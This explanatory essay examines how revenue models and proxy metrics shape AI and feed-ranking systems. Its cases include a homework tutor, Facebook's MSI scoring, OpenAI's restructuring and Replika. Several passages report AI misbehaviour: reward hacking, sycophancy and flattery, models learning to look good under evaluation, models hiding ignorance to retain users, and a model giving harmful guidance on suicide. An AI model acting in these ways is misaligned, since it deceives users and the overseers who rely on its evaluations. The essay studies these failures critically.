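# How commercial development contexts shape the objectives and design choices of AI systems

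## How a business goal becomes the behaviour of an AI system

Companies build most of the AI systems that people use, and a company needs users, revenue or investment to survive. Those needs affect what its engineers train a system to do, the product's default settings, and what staff check before release. They do so through smaller decisions about what to measure and what to improve, and rarely through a direct instruction to the system to make money. Most of these decisions seem reasonable at the time.

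Many of these systems contain a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are well-known examples. Both companies are frontier developers, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The software that ranks posts on a social network works differently, but its makers also have to choose a number to increase.

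### The chain from revenue to behaviour

In this invented example, a company charges parents a monthly fee for a chatbot that helps children with their mathematics homework. The table shows how that fee affects what a child sees on the screen.

| Step | What it is | In the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of revenue | Who pays, and for what | Parents pay by the month |
| Business goal | What has to happen for the money to keep coming | Children learn, so parents renew |
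| Proxy metric | A measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure directly | The stars a child gives after each session |
| Reward signal or ranking formula | The score that makes some outputs of a model more likely and others less; in a news feed, the formula that orders the posts | Replies score higher if children are likely to give them five stars |
| Default | The setting a product has unless the user changes it | The full solution appears at once; "hints only" is in a menu |
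| Launch decision | The choice to release a version to everyone | The new version goes out if ratings rise |
| Behaviour | What users meet | A friendly tutor that gives away the answers |

Learning no longer appears in the right-hand column after the second row, although nobody decided to drop it. The exam that measures learning is in June, but ratings arrive every evening, and a team that releases a new version every fortnight needs a measure that is available in time. People can still intervene at any row. For example, a manager can refuse to launch a version with higher ratings, or a designer can make hints the default.

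### Where a company's choices enter training

Developers make a language model in stages. In pretraining, they run an enormous collection of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. A large run uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, sometimes hundreds of thousands, for weeks or months. The budget therefore determines much about the model before developers consider how it should respond to users. This includes the model's size, which affects how much each later answer costs to produce. Commercial goals can also affect the choice of text, since a firm that hopes to sell to programmers has a reason to collect more code.

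*How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*, an explainer from Georgetown University's CSET, points out that a model fresh from pretraining can be hard to use and can produce harmful text. Developers therefore fine-tune it, in part by giving it examples of good replies and training it to write similar ones, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Somebody has to decide what a good reply is, including whether it should be brief or end with an offer of more help. The model learns these choices from the examples, and users experience them as its personality.

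In reinforcement learning, the model writes a reply, the reply receives a score (the reward signal), and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to predict people's preferences, and then scores far more replies than human raters could. For code and mathematics, developers often use an automatic check instead, such as whether a program passes its tests. The company picks the raters, writes their instructions, and decides whether a customer's thumbs-up should count.

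Engineers then build the finished model into a product by adding standing instructions (the system prompt), filters, connections to other software, and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations. With enough connections, the model can work as an agent, which carries out many steps towards a goal by itself, rather than as a tool, which answers one request and waits for the next. Most defaults are set at this stage, and they matter because many people never open the settings menu.

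### Why a good measure goes bad

The problem with the tutor's star ratings is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. The law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Suppose the tutor starts with an average rating of 3.9 stars, and its pupils average 61 per cent in the June exam. The team trains the model to get higher ratings, and at first it learns to explain more clearly. Ratings rise to 4.4 and the exam average to 68 per cent, so the rating seems to be an excellent guide to how well the tutor teaches. As training continues, the model's explanations become harder to improve, and it starts to give finished answers and praise wrong working, because tired pupils rate these highly too. Ratings reach 4.8, but the exam average falls to 60 per cent.

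If G is the goal and M is the measure, then M = G + error, where the error is the difference between them. Anyone who picks the versions with the highest M gets some that are high in G and some that are only high in error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) examines what happens as the selection gets stricter. The outcome depends on whether extreme errors are more common than extreme real gains. As extreme errors become more common, the correlation between M and G among the top scorers falls towards zero, and further optimisation is useless. Past that point the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. The tutor was heading into this harmful range somewhere between 4.4 and 4.8 stars.

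*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of the field, calls a reward misspecified whenever it fails to rank outputs as the developers' true objective would. For example, a hint teaches a child stuck on a fraction more than the full answer does, but the full answer earns more stars. A model that exploits such a flaw to score well without doing what its designers intended is reward hacking. Misalignment is the broader term for a system pursuing goals or behaving in ways that its developers or users did not intend. According to the survey, reward hacking in large models rarely looks like total failure. The model learns to look good under evaluation, so a company that relies on the same evaluation to decide whether to launch can easily miss the problem.

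*Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model for legal reasoning on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers, while also logging a true reward. Over roughly 15,000 scorings, the proxy rose from -0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, they averaged 1.02 and 0.03. Anyone watching only the proxy would have seen steady progress, although the model hardly improved by the true measure. The researchers had picked a proxy that a model could satisfy without being right, so the result shows how this failure can happen but not how often commercial reward signals fail this badly.

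Developers know about the problem and take precautions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common one, which is to penalise the model for drifting too far from a reference version. It also cites Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower a model's score on a better one. The book recommends testing the final system in other ways, including against human judgments kept out of training. This testing takes time and money, so a company in a hurry to release has a reason to do less of it.

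### What each source of revenue rewards

Who pays for an AI system partly determines how far a proxy metric diverges from users' interests. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists the company's lines of business as advertising, consumer subscriptions, enterprise products and usage-based access for developers who build on its models. Investors also provide money, expecting future revenue.

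A subscriber pays the same fee for one question a month or a thousand, so the company earns money when subscribers renew or move to a more expensive plan. Because consumers can usually cancel within a month, companies track engagement (how often, how long and how actively people use a product) to predict who will stay. But each reply uses computing power, so heavy use on a flat fee raises the company's costs without raising its revenue. Subscriptions therefore give companies a stronger reason to encourage people to return than to make each visit longer.

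Sales to businesses and developers, which make up a large part of the market, work differently because the bill often rises with use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that business customers now bring in more than half of the company's revenue, according to a Chinese business news brief by 吕 (2026), *OpenAI企业收入过半，2027年将做好上市准备*. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimates that the share for Anthropic was about 80 per cent in June. It also estimates, conservatively, that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 140 per cent of what they had spent a year before. This kind of revenue gives AI companies a reason to build models that do work employers will pay for, and agents that do a lot of it.

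Business customers do object to the cost of AI. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) relays a consultant's story of an unnamed client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. The story is second-hand, but the worry about cost also shows up in Anthropic's accounts. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the company's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026. Business customers who see the bill and can switch suppliers are a real check on waste, but a poorer one on faults that appear in neither the bill nor the finished work.

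With advertising, the advertiser pays instead of the user. O'Reilly (2024), in *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money*, describes research on Amazon, where people tend to click on whatever is at the top of the search results, including paid placements. The most-clicked advertisements were on average 17 per cent more expensive than the alternatives, and Amazon's own algorithms ranked them 33 per cent lower. Amazon disputes this, saying that the research overstates limited data and that the company clearly marks every advertisement as sponsored. Advertising in AI is still new. According to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, OpenAI put its advertising income at a rate of $1 billion a year in August 2026, while its total revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion. At those rates, advertising made up about a fortieth of revenue.

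Investors pay for future growth. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the company's application to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it. Nolan reports that it had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, while its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that quarter's pace, the commitments equal some thirteen years of revenue, so the company has little choice but to grow. Its legal form weighs somewhat against this pressure. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but leaves open how much each should count.

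### Design and selection

Some behaviour is deliberate. For example, a product team may want a chatbot to end every reply with a question so that people keep typing, and there is probably a record of that decision. Behaviour can also come about through selection. Nobody intends it, but the versions of the system that have it do better in testing, so the company keeps them.

Much of this testing is A/B testing, in which a company gives randomly chosen users a new version and compares them with users on the old one. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests filter the changes developers make. Developers change their products all the time, and the post counts 92 changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in October 2025 alone. A change made for one purpose tends to have other effects, since a single new line in a system prompt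 alters how the model handles every request. If the company releases only the changes after which more users come back, the product drifts towards whatever brings users back. Better help would do that, but so would sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users even when this makes its answers less accurate or harms their interests. A model might also stop admitting ignorance, since admitting it could lead users to try a competitor.

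The post offers little direct evidence for its inference that retention is the main metric in these tests, though OpenAI has confirmed that it looks at A/B results before a release. The post also argues that the effect so far has probably been small, because each test yields only one bit of information, which is whether to release the change. That seems right for A/B tests alone. Training directly on users' ratings would have a much stronger effect, because it works on individual replies.

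Features can have unplanned effects too. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* reports that context from earlier interactions made four of the five models tested more agreeable. A condensed profile of the user in the model's memory had the largest effect. The obvious purpose of a memory feature is to spare users from repeating themselves. But if users also like a chatbot that agrees with them, the feature could pass its A/B test partly for that reason, and the company might never find out.

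Commercial pressure may have led a system to flatter customers even if no memo ordered engineers to make it do so, because someone still chose the metric. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame commercial pressure too readily. *Incentives and Selection*, another forum post, argues that many arguments about AI threats show only that a system could do something, and skip the questions of whether it would be profitable and whether training favours it. A behaviour can be profitable without training favouring it, and vice versa.

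### Costs that fall on strangers

Customers correct some of these failures. A parent whose child does badly in June can cancel, which gives the tutor company a reason to look beyond its star ratings. But this works only when the person harmed is also a customer and notices the harm. Buyers and sellers have little reason to avoid a negative externality, which is a harm that falls on people outside their transaction. For example, a coding agent might quickly finish a program that works well enough for the buyer to pay the developer, but leave a security hole that thieves later use to steal strangers' medical records.

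Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, lasting loss of human control or the collapse of vital systems. Nearly all of that harm would be an externality, because most of the victims would have had no part in buying or selling the AI system. Connecting a tutor with inflated ratings to harm on this scale requires an argument, and economists and lawyers have tried to supply one with models of races between developers and studies of the limits of liability.

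O'Reilly holds that risks from a company's incentives are unusual because they can be known in advance: an outsider who cannot predict a technology can still see how its owner makes money. But the Amazon example relies on hindsight, and knowing that a company sells advertising does not show how its engineers will respond. Finding that out requires asking the same questions about particular products: what the company measured and rewarded; who, if anyone, asked what the system was for and how people were using it; and what effects followed for users and everyone else.

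## Facebook's news feed and the score for social interaction

Facebook's news feed, the scrolling list of posts on the site's opening page, is the best-documented case of a company choosing a proxy metric and then learning what behavior it rewarded. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed many internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress, and journalists obtained redacted copies. The documents include memos in which staff explain how they chose the numbers in a formula for scoring posts, and later ones in which their colleagues describe what politicians in Poland and Spain were doing to score well on it.

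Facebook, whose parent company is now called Meta, sells its users' attention to advertisers. Advertising brought in nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz's Wall Street Journal report on the documents. The platform's nearly three billion users spent most of their time there on the feed. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin note in *Here’s What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the company had warned investors for years that a fall in engagement could seriously harm its revenue.

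### Why Facebook changed the feed

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined through 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. The company's teams never established why, though they suspected that video and other professional material was part of the problem. They feared that users might eventually stop using the site.

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's well-being than contact with others, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The documents show the business motive he left out, but they don't show that his stated motive was false. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into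 zombies, and also said that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Facebook had a defensible goal for its feed, but still needed a way to measure it numerically.

Facebook's staff had little more than a month to find a way to score social interaction. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes a December 2017 note in which they explained their method. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about "what feedback they find meaningful to give and to receive." People cared more about who was interacting with them than about whether they received a comment or a like. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, which they saw as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook also drew on experiments in which it gave some posts a few more likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write.

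The weights combined what users said they valued with what kept them posting. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society pointed out that the note doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. Knowing that someone values hearing from a sister doesn't show how they feel about being shouted at by a stranger, though both arrive as comments. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was based on a significant amount of research, and that the company had tried three versions on a subset of users before launch.

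### How the score worked

The published accounts agree on most of the point values but differ on replies to event invitations.

| Interaction | Metz, from the December 2017 note, for the first half of 2018 | Hagey and Horwitz, no date given |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 | 5 |
| Answer to an event invitation | 15 | 5 for a reply to an invite, 30 for an RSVP |
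| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 30 |

Facebook classed a comment as significant if it contained at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. The point values changed later, most of all for the "angry" reaction. The reaction was still worth the same as other reactions in December 2019, had dropped to 1.5 points by September 2020, and was due to go to zero around 1 October 2020.

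Suppose one user posts a photograph of a new puppy, which gets 200 likes, 10 reactions and 2 significant comments. Another posts an article about immigration, which gets 40 likes, 60 reactions and 20 significant comments. Before any adjustment for closeness, the scores are:

- Puppy: (200 × 1) + (10 × 5) + (2 × 30) = 310
- Immigration: (40 × 1) + (60 × 5) + (20 × 30) = 940

The puppy post drew 212 interactions and the article 120, yet the article scores three times as high. Its comments alone account for 600 points, and a five-word insult counts as much as a kind remark of the same length. The feed had to order posts before users reacted to them, so the ranking software relied on predictions of how people would respond.

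The closeness multipliers could reverse this result. If strangers made all the responses to the article, its score would fall to 282, below that of a puppy post with responses from close friends. But the discount doesn't change how two posts rank against each other if both attract strangers, so a newspaper or political party competing with others of its kind still gained by provoking comments.

### What the staff found

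Before the problem appeared, at least one employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts. By the summer of 2018, many of the users Facebook's data scientists surveyed said the quality of their feeds had dropped. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that BuzzFeed's most divisive material was now spreading best. He cited a post headed "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. Peretti had an interest in the outcome because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic. But a Facebook researcher checked that November and found that links to BuzzFeed with more negative comments tended to get more clicks, as did links to 13 other popular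 publishers and domains.

In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported complaints they had heard in conversations with European political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 per cent negative because of the new algorithm. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

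Also in 2019, Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of the Washington Post's reporting on the documents. Other researchers at the company found the same kinds of material overrepresented among reshares.

By the company's usual measures, however, the change had worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Accounts of its effect on time spent conflict. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to a November 2019 research note described by Metz, MSI increased both time spent looking at the feed and revenue. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on the site,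 but neither report confirms this.

Facebook acted quickly when the score reduced usage, but it took much longer to make a change in response to the complaints about outrage. In April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily users on Android phones in India, and by the end of September the company was using a mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries.

### The repairs and their price

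One proposed fix was to reduce the influence of "downstream MSI", the part of the formula that raised a post's position if the software predicted that people would comment on it or share it as it passed along a chain of reshares. Doing this for civic and health information cut the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed extending it to other subjects. According to her April 2020 memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

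In 2018, Zuckerberg presented meaningful social interactions (MSI) as a way to serve users' well-being, even if it reduced engagement. In 2020, a fix meant to improve what users saw could proceed only if it did not lower MSI, so the metric had become a goal in itself. In August 2021, however, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

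As another fix, Facebook demoted posts that its software classified as bad, for example by halving their scores. This moved most of them well down the feed, but a few had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top.

Facebook cut the weight of the angry reaction further, though not purely because of the evidence. The proposal from July 2020 mentions a discussion with the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 points would be "more externally defendable". After the weight was set to zero, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing material and graphic violence, and that their activity on the site did not change. The example above might suggest a smaller effect, because even if all 60 reactions to the immigration article were angry, a weight of zero would lower its score only from 940 to 640, which is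 still twice the puppy's.

Facebook made this safety change without any loss of growth that it could measure, after reactions had carried extra weight for about three years. Other repairs might still have reduced engagement, because the angry reaction was only one term in the formula and Facebook never applied the broader cut to downstream MSI. But managers who assume a trade-off between safety and growth may never test whether it exists.

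### Did the formula make people angrier?

The Facebook spokeswoman who spoke to Metz said MSI was no "sea change", because the feed already took likes, comments and shares into account. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, argued that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company employed a team to catch this. Andy Stone, another spokesman, said a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

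Stone's point is hard to answer from the documents alone. In Spain, for example, a security firm measured a 43 per cent rise in insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society over 15 months. But those months followed the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have raised tempers under any ranking formula. Researchers have to compare feeds directly to separate the effect of ranking from other causes.

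Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the ranked feed on Twitter, now X, with a chronological one. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of them, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. The newest tweets already reflect users' choices about whom to follow, so those choices can't explain any extra anger in the ranked tweets.

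The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied). They also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranking kept people on the site longer. Milli and colleagues assembled a third set from the tweets that users said they wanted. This set contained less anger and hostility, but it may have contained more posts that readers already agreed with.

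This is good evidence that ranking by engagement can promote hostile posts, at least on a platform similar to Facebook. It doesn't show any lasting change in people's opinions. The best-known evidence on that question comes from a set of large experiments that Meta's researchers and independent academics ran during the 2020 US election. In one of them, reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), the researchers moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to feeds that showed the newest posts first. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, which is consistent with a Facebook presentation from May 2018 that said usage "immediately drops" wherever the company turns ranking off.

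On Facebook, people with chronological feeds saw less uncivil language, but on both platforms they saw more political material and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change. The attitudes of people whose feeds had fewer reshares did not change either, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center interview about the studies with Princeton political scientist Andy Guess. In a Nature commentary, *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, Garcia (2023) concluded that the results show the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarisation.

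*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a later experiment that made a narrower change and found an effect. During the summer of 2024, researchers used a browser extension, without the company's involvement, to move posts expressing partisan hostility up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. The paper reports that this changed how people felt about the opposing party. People who saw less hostility reported about 5 points less anger while using the feed, and people who saw more of it reported about 5 points more, but these changes in anger did not persist after the experiment. The two results are compatible because a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and brings in other political ones, while the extension moved only hostile posts.

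The researchers also found no measurable effect on how often people visited X or how many posts they reshared or liked. That fits Facebook's experience with the angry reaction. However, the sample could have been too small to detect a loss of one per cent, which a company with billions of users would notice.

None of these experiments could test the effect that the Polish and Spanish parties described. Each changed the feeds of only some participants, too few to give a party reason to rewrite its posts. If the formula mainly affected what politicians and publishers chose to write, taking one reader out of the ranked feed would barely reduce that effect, since the reader would still live among people who argue in the new style. The evidence for this effect is the parties' own testimony, and a party that has turned to negative messaging has reason to blame somebody else. It is therefore unproven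 that MSI left whole countries more divided, although the claim that it rewarded anger is well supported.

### The Los Angeles verdict and what followed

Courts have since taken up a different harm, compulsive use by children. On 25 March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, and said that compulsive use had contributed to her depression and body dysmorphia. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026).

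Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters rather than on posts. They also showed the jury internal documents, including one about the need to attract children as "tweens" to succeed with teenagers. The jury found that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the risks, and that this was a substantial factor in the harm to her.

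The jury did not have to decide whether the companies had created her problems in the first place. The companies pointed to records of abuse at home and to a therapist who had never noted social media as a factor. The verdict did not establish that social media harms young people in general, and it did not cover the 2018 formula. A similar case against that formula might be harder to bring, because a rule for choosing between users' posts is harder to separate from the posts than an autoplay button is.

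The trial judge refused in June to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The trial was meant to be the first of several to test thousands of similar claims, but no second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict. In the case first chosen as the next trial, YouTube and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled, and the plaintiff dropped the claim against Meta in July. The replacement case reached jury selection. Meta then settled on 30 October, and Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial* reports that Snap settled the following Monday. The settlements spare the companies another verdict, but they also leave the legal theory dependent on one jury's decision, which is still under appeal.

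State governments have obtained more from Meta. In New Mexico, a jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in March for misleading consumers about safety, and a judge added $567 million in August. Later that month, Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general for up to $17 billion over ten years. Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that Meta's profit in the previous quarter was around $16 billion. Meta denied the allegations but agreed to a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18, which only a parent can lift. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the limit falls to one hour and Meta's payment rises. This arrangement reduces the disadvantage to Meta of acting before its competitors.

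Meta must also offer under-18s a feed without algorithmic personalisation. EPIC, a privacy group, objects that teenagers must opt in to this feed, and that the settlement lets Meta use behavioural data to work out how to hold users' attention.

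## OpenAI's turn to consumer products and the question of what ChatGPT is for

Facebook's managers knew what they wanted from the news feed but struggled to measure it. OpenAI's managers had a mission that covered all of humanity, but when ChatGPT became popular, almost by accident, nobody had settled what it was for. Staff had asked how people were using the company's models, and in 2020 some of them identified a danger that would return with ChatGPT. But OpenAI didn't study ChatGPT's effect on users' emotional lives until it had been public for nearly two years.

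### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

A group of researchers and technology investors, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, founded OpenAI in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. OpenAI (2015) described itself as a nonprofit that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." It did not name a product or intended users, which is normal for a research laboratory.

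By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the best AI systems needed far more computing power than they had planned for, at a cost of billions of dollars. In March of that year OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company under the control of the nonprofit's board. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. The company had about 100 employees and said it would focus "exclusively on developing new AI technologies, not commercial products." It hoped to wait until it had created safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before working out how to pay investors. Its charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

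That position lasted fifteen months. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) acknowledged that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, but said this "would mean changing our focus", so it would license technology to Microsoft instead. In June 2020 it launched a commercial product, an API that lets other companies' software send text to OpenAI's models and get text back. OpenAI (2020) said that products were one way to fund its mission, and that working with customers would teach it how to deploy later systems safely.

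ChatGPT followed in late 2022. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) call it a "slapdash demonstration" that unexpectedly made OpenAI a consumer technology giant. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI hired thousands of people, many from firms that try to keep users looking at a screen. In November 2023 the board fired Altman, by then the chief executive, but he returned within days.

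In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on profits. The business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in which all owners hold ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26 per cent at that point, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its safety committee oversees the whole business.

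These are strong powers, but the people who hold them have reasons not to use them. At the start, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is its stake in the company. A tax filing valued that stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to the New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants that year. The nonprofit also stood to gain from growth under the old structure, since it would have received everything above the cap. The larger change is for the other owners, whose gains are no longer capped.

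OpenAI has also prepared to sell shares to the public. In June, Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that the company had submitted a confidential filing. In September, OpenAI ruled out a listing that year, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026).

### The contract that put a price on AGI

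For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The term was meant to keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands. It meant the two companies needed a way to decide when AGI existed, and the definition in OpenAI's charter would give a court little guidance. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the terms changed.

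| Date of terms | How the companies would recognise AGI | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The charter's general definition | Microsoft would license "pre-AGI" technology |
| 2023 | OpenAI's systems can generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | Microsoft's commercial rights |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it | Microsoft's exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue |
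| April 2026 | No test | Nothing in the published payment terms |

The 2023 terms became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents OpenAI had given to investors. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, so the threshold was probably many years away.

The term used profit as a proxy for general intelligence because accountants can measure profit. It governed who would own what, not how models were trained, so it doesn't mean OpenAI's researchers were aiming for $100 billion. But it weakened the original protection. OpenAI could have built a system that outperformed people at most work, and Microsoft would still have kept its rights until the technology could earn enough to pay the earliest investors in full.

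The October 2025 agreement replaced the profit test with the expert panel, but it also reduced what the panel's decision could change. Microsoft (2025) announced that its rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. In April 2026, the companies agreed that OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison takes this phrase to mean that the AGI clause is dead, as does The Verge. Microsoft's licence also stopped being exclusive, which gave OpenAI more commercial freedom.

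### Replika and a use that staff foresaw

When OpenAI opened its API in 2020, it reviewed each proposed use of its models before the developer's product could go live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the product was, how the developer planned to deal with misuse, and who the end users were. The company also said it would cut off any application that caused people physical, emotional or psychological harm.

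VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reports that Replika, an app in which people create chatbot friends, piloted OpenAI's API before the API launched. Replika's use boomed during the pandemic, and its former head of AI told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

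Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, was alarmed that vulnerable people were trusting a model that nobody had trained to give therapy. She tested how OpenAI's technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the problem in memos and on Slack. Krueger and some colleagues thought letting Replika use the technology was risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

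Krueger told the reporters that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She said this in 2025, when OpenAI was already facing wrongful-death lawsuits, and hindsight can make an old warning seem clearer than it was. But her tests and the staff debate came years before ChatGPT, and the ban shows that managers took at least part of the problem seriously.

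The ban dealt with only part of the problem, though. Someone can rely on a chatbot to get through a depression without exchanging any erotic messages. OpenAI's wider rule against psychological harm could in principle have covered such cases, but only if reviewers recognised dependence as a harm.

Krueger and Steven Adler, who also worked on the Replika question, co-wrote OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The post reports that the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, its language model at the time, and that the misuse often took forms it had not expected, such as spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. Both examples involve a user doing something wrong, whereas a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night is using it much as its makers intended. A team that looks for misuse therefore has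 no reason to notice that person.

### Counting visits

Nick Turley, who had worked at Dropbox and Instacart, joined OpenAI in the summer of 2022 to help develop products that would make money. Early in 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm, which it later bought, to track ChatGPT's usage over periods from an hour to a month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the step was "controversial at the time." OpenAI's researchers had judged their work by whether a demonstration impressed people, and he recalled them asking, "Why would it matter if people use the thing or not?"

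By Turley's account, the researchers objected that usage was irrelevant, not that pursuing it could harm users. He had a good answer, which was that a demonstration can impress experts and still be useless to everyone else, while people who return to a product have usually got something from it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, made the same case in 2025, saying the company looks at whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to."

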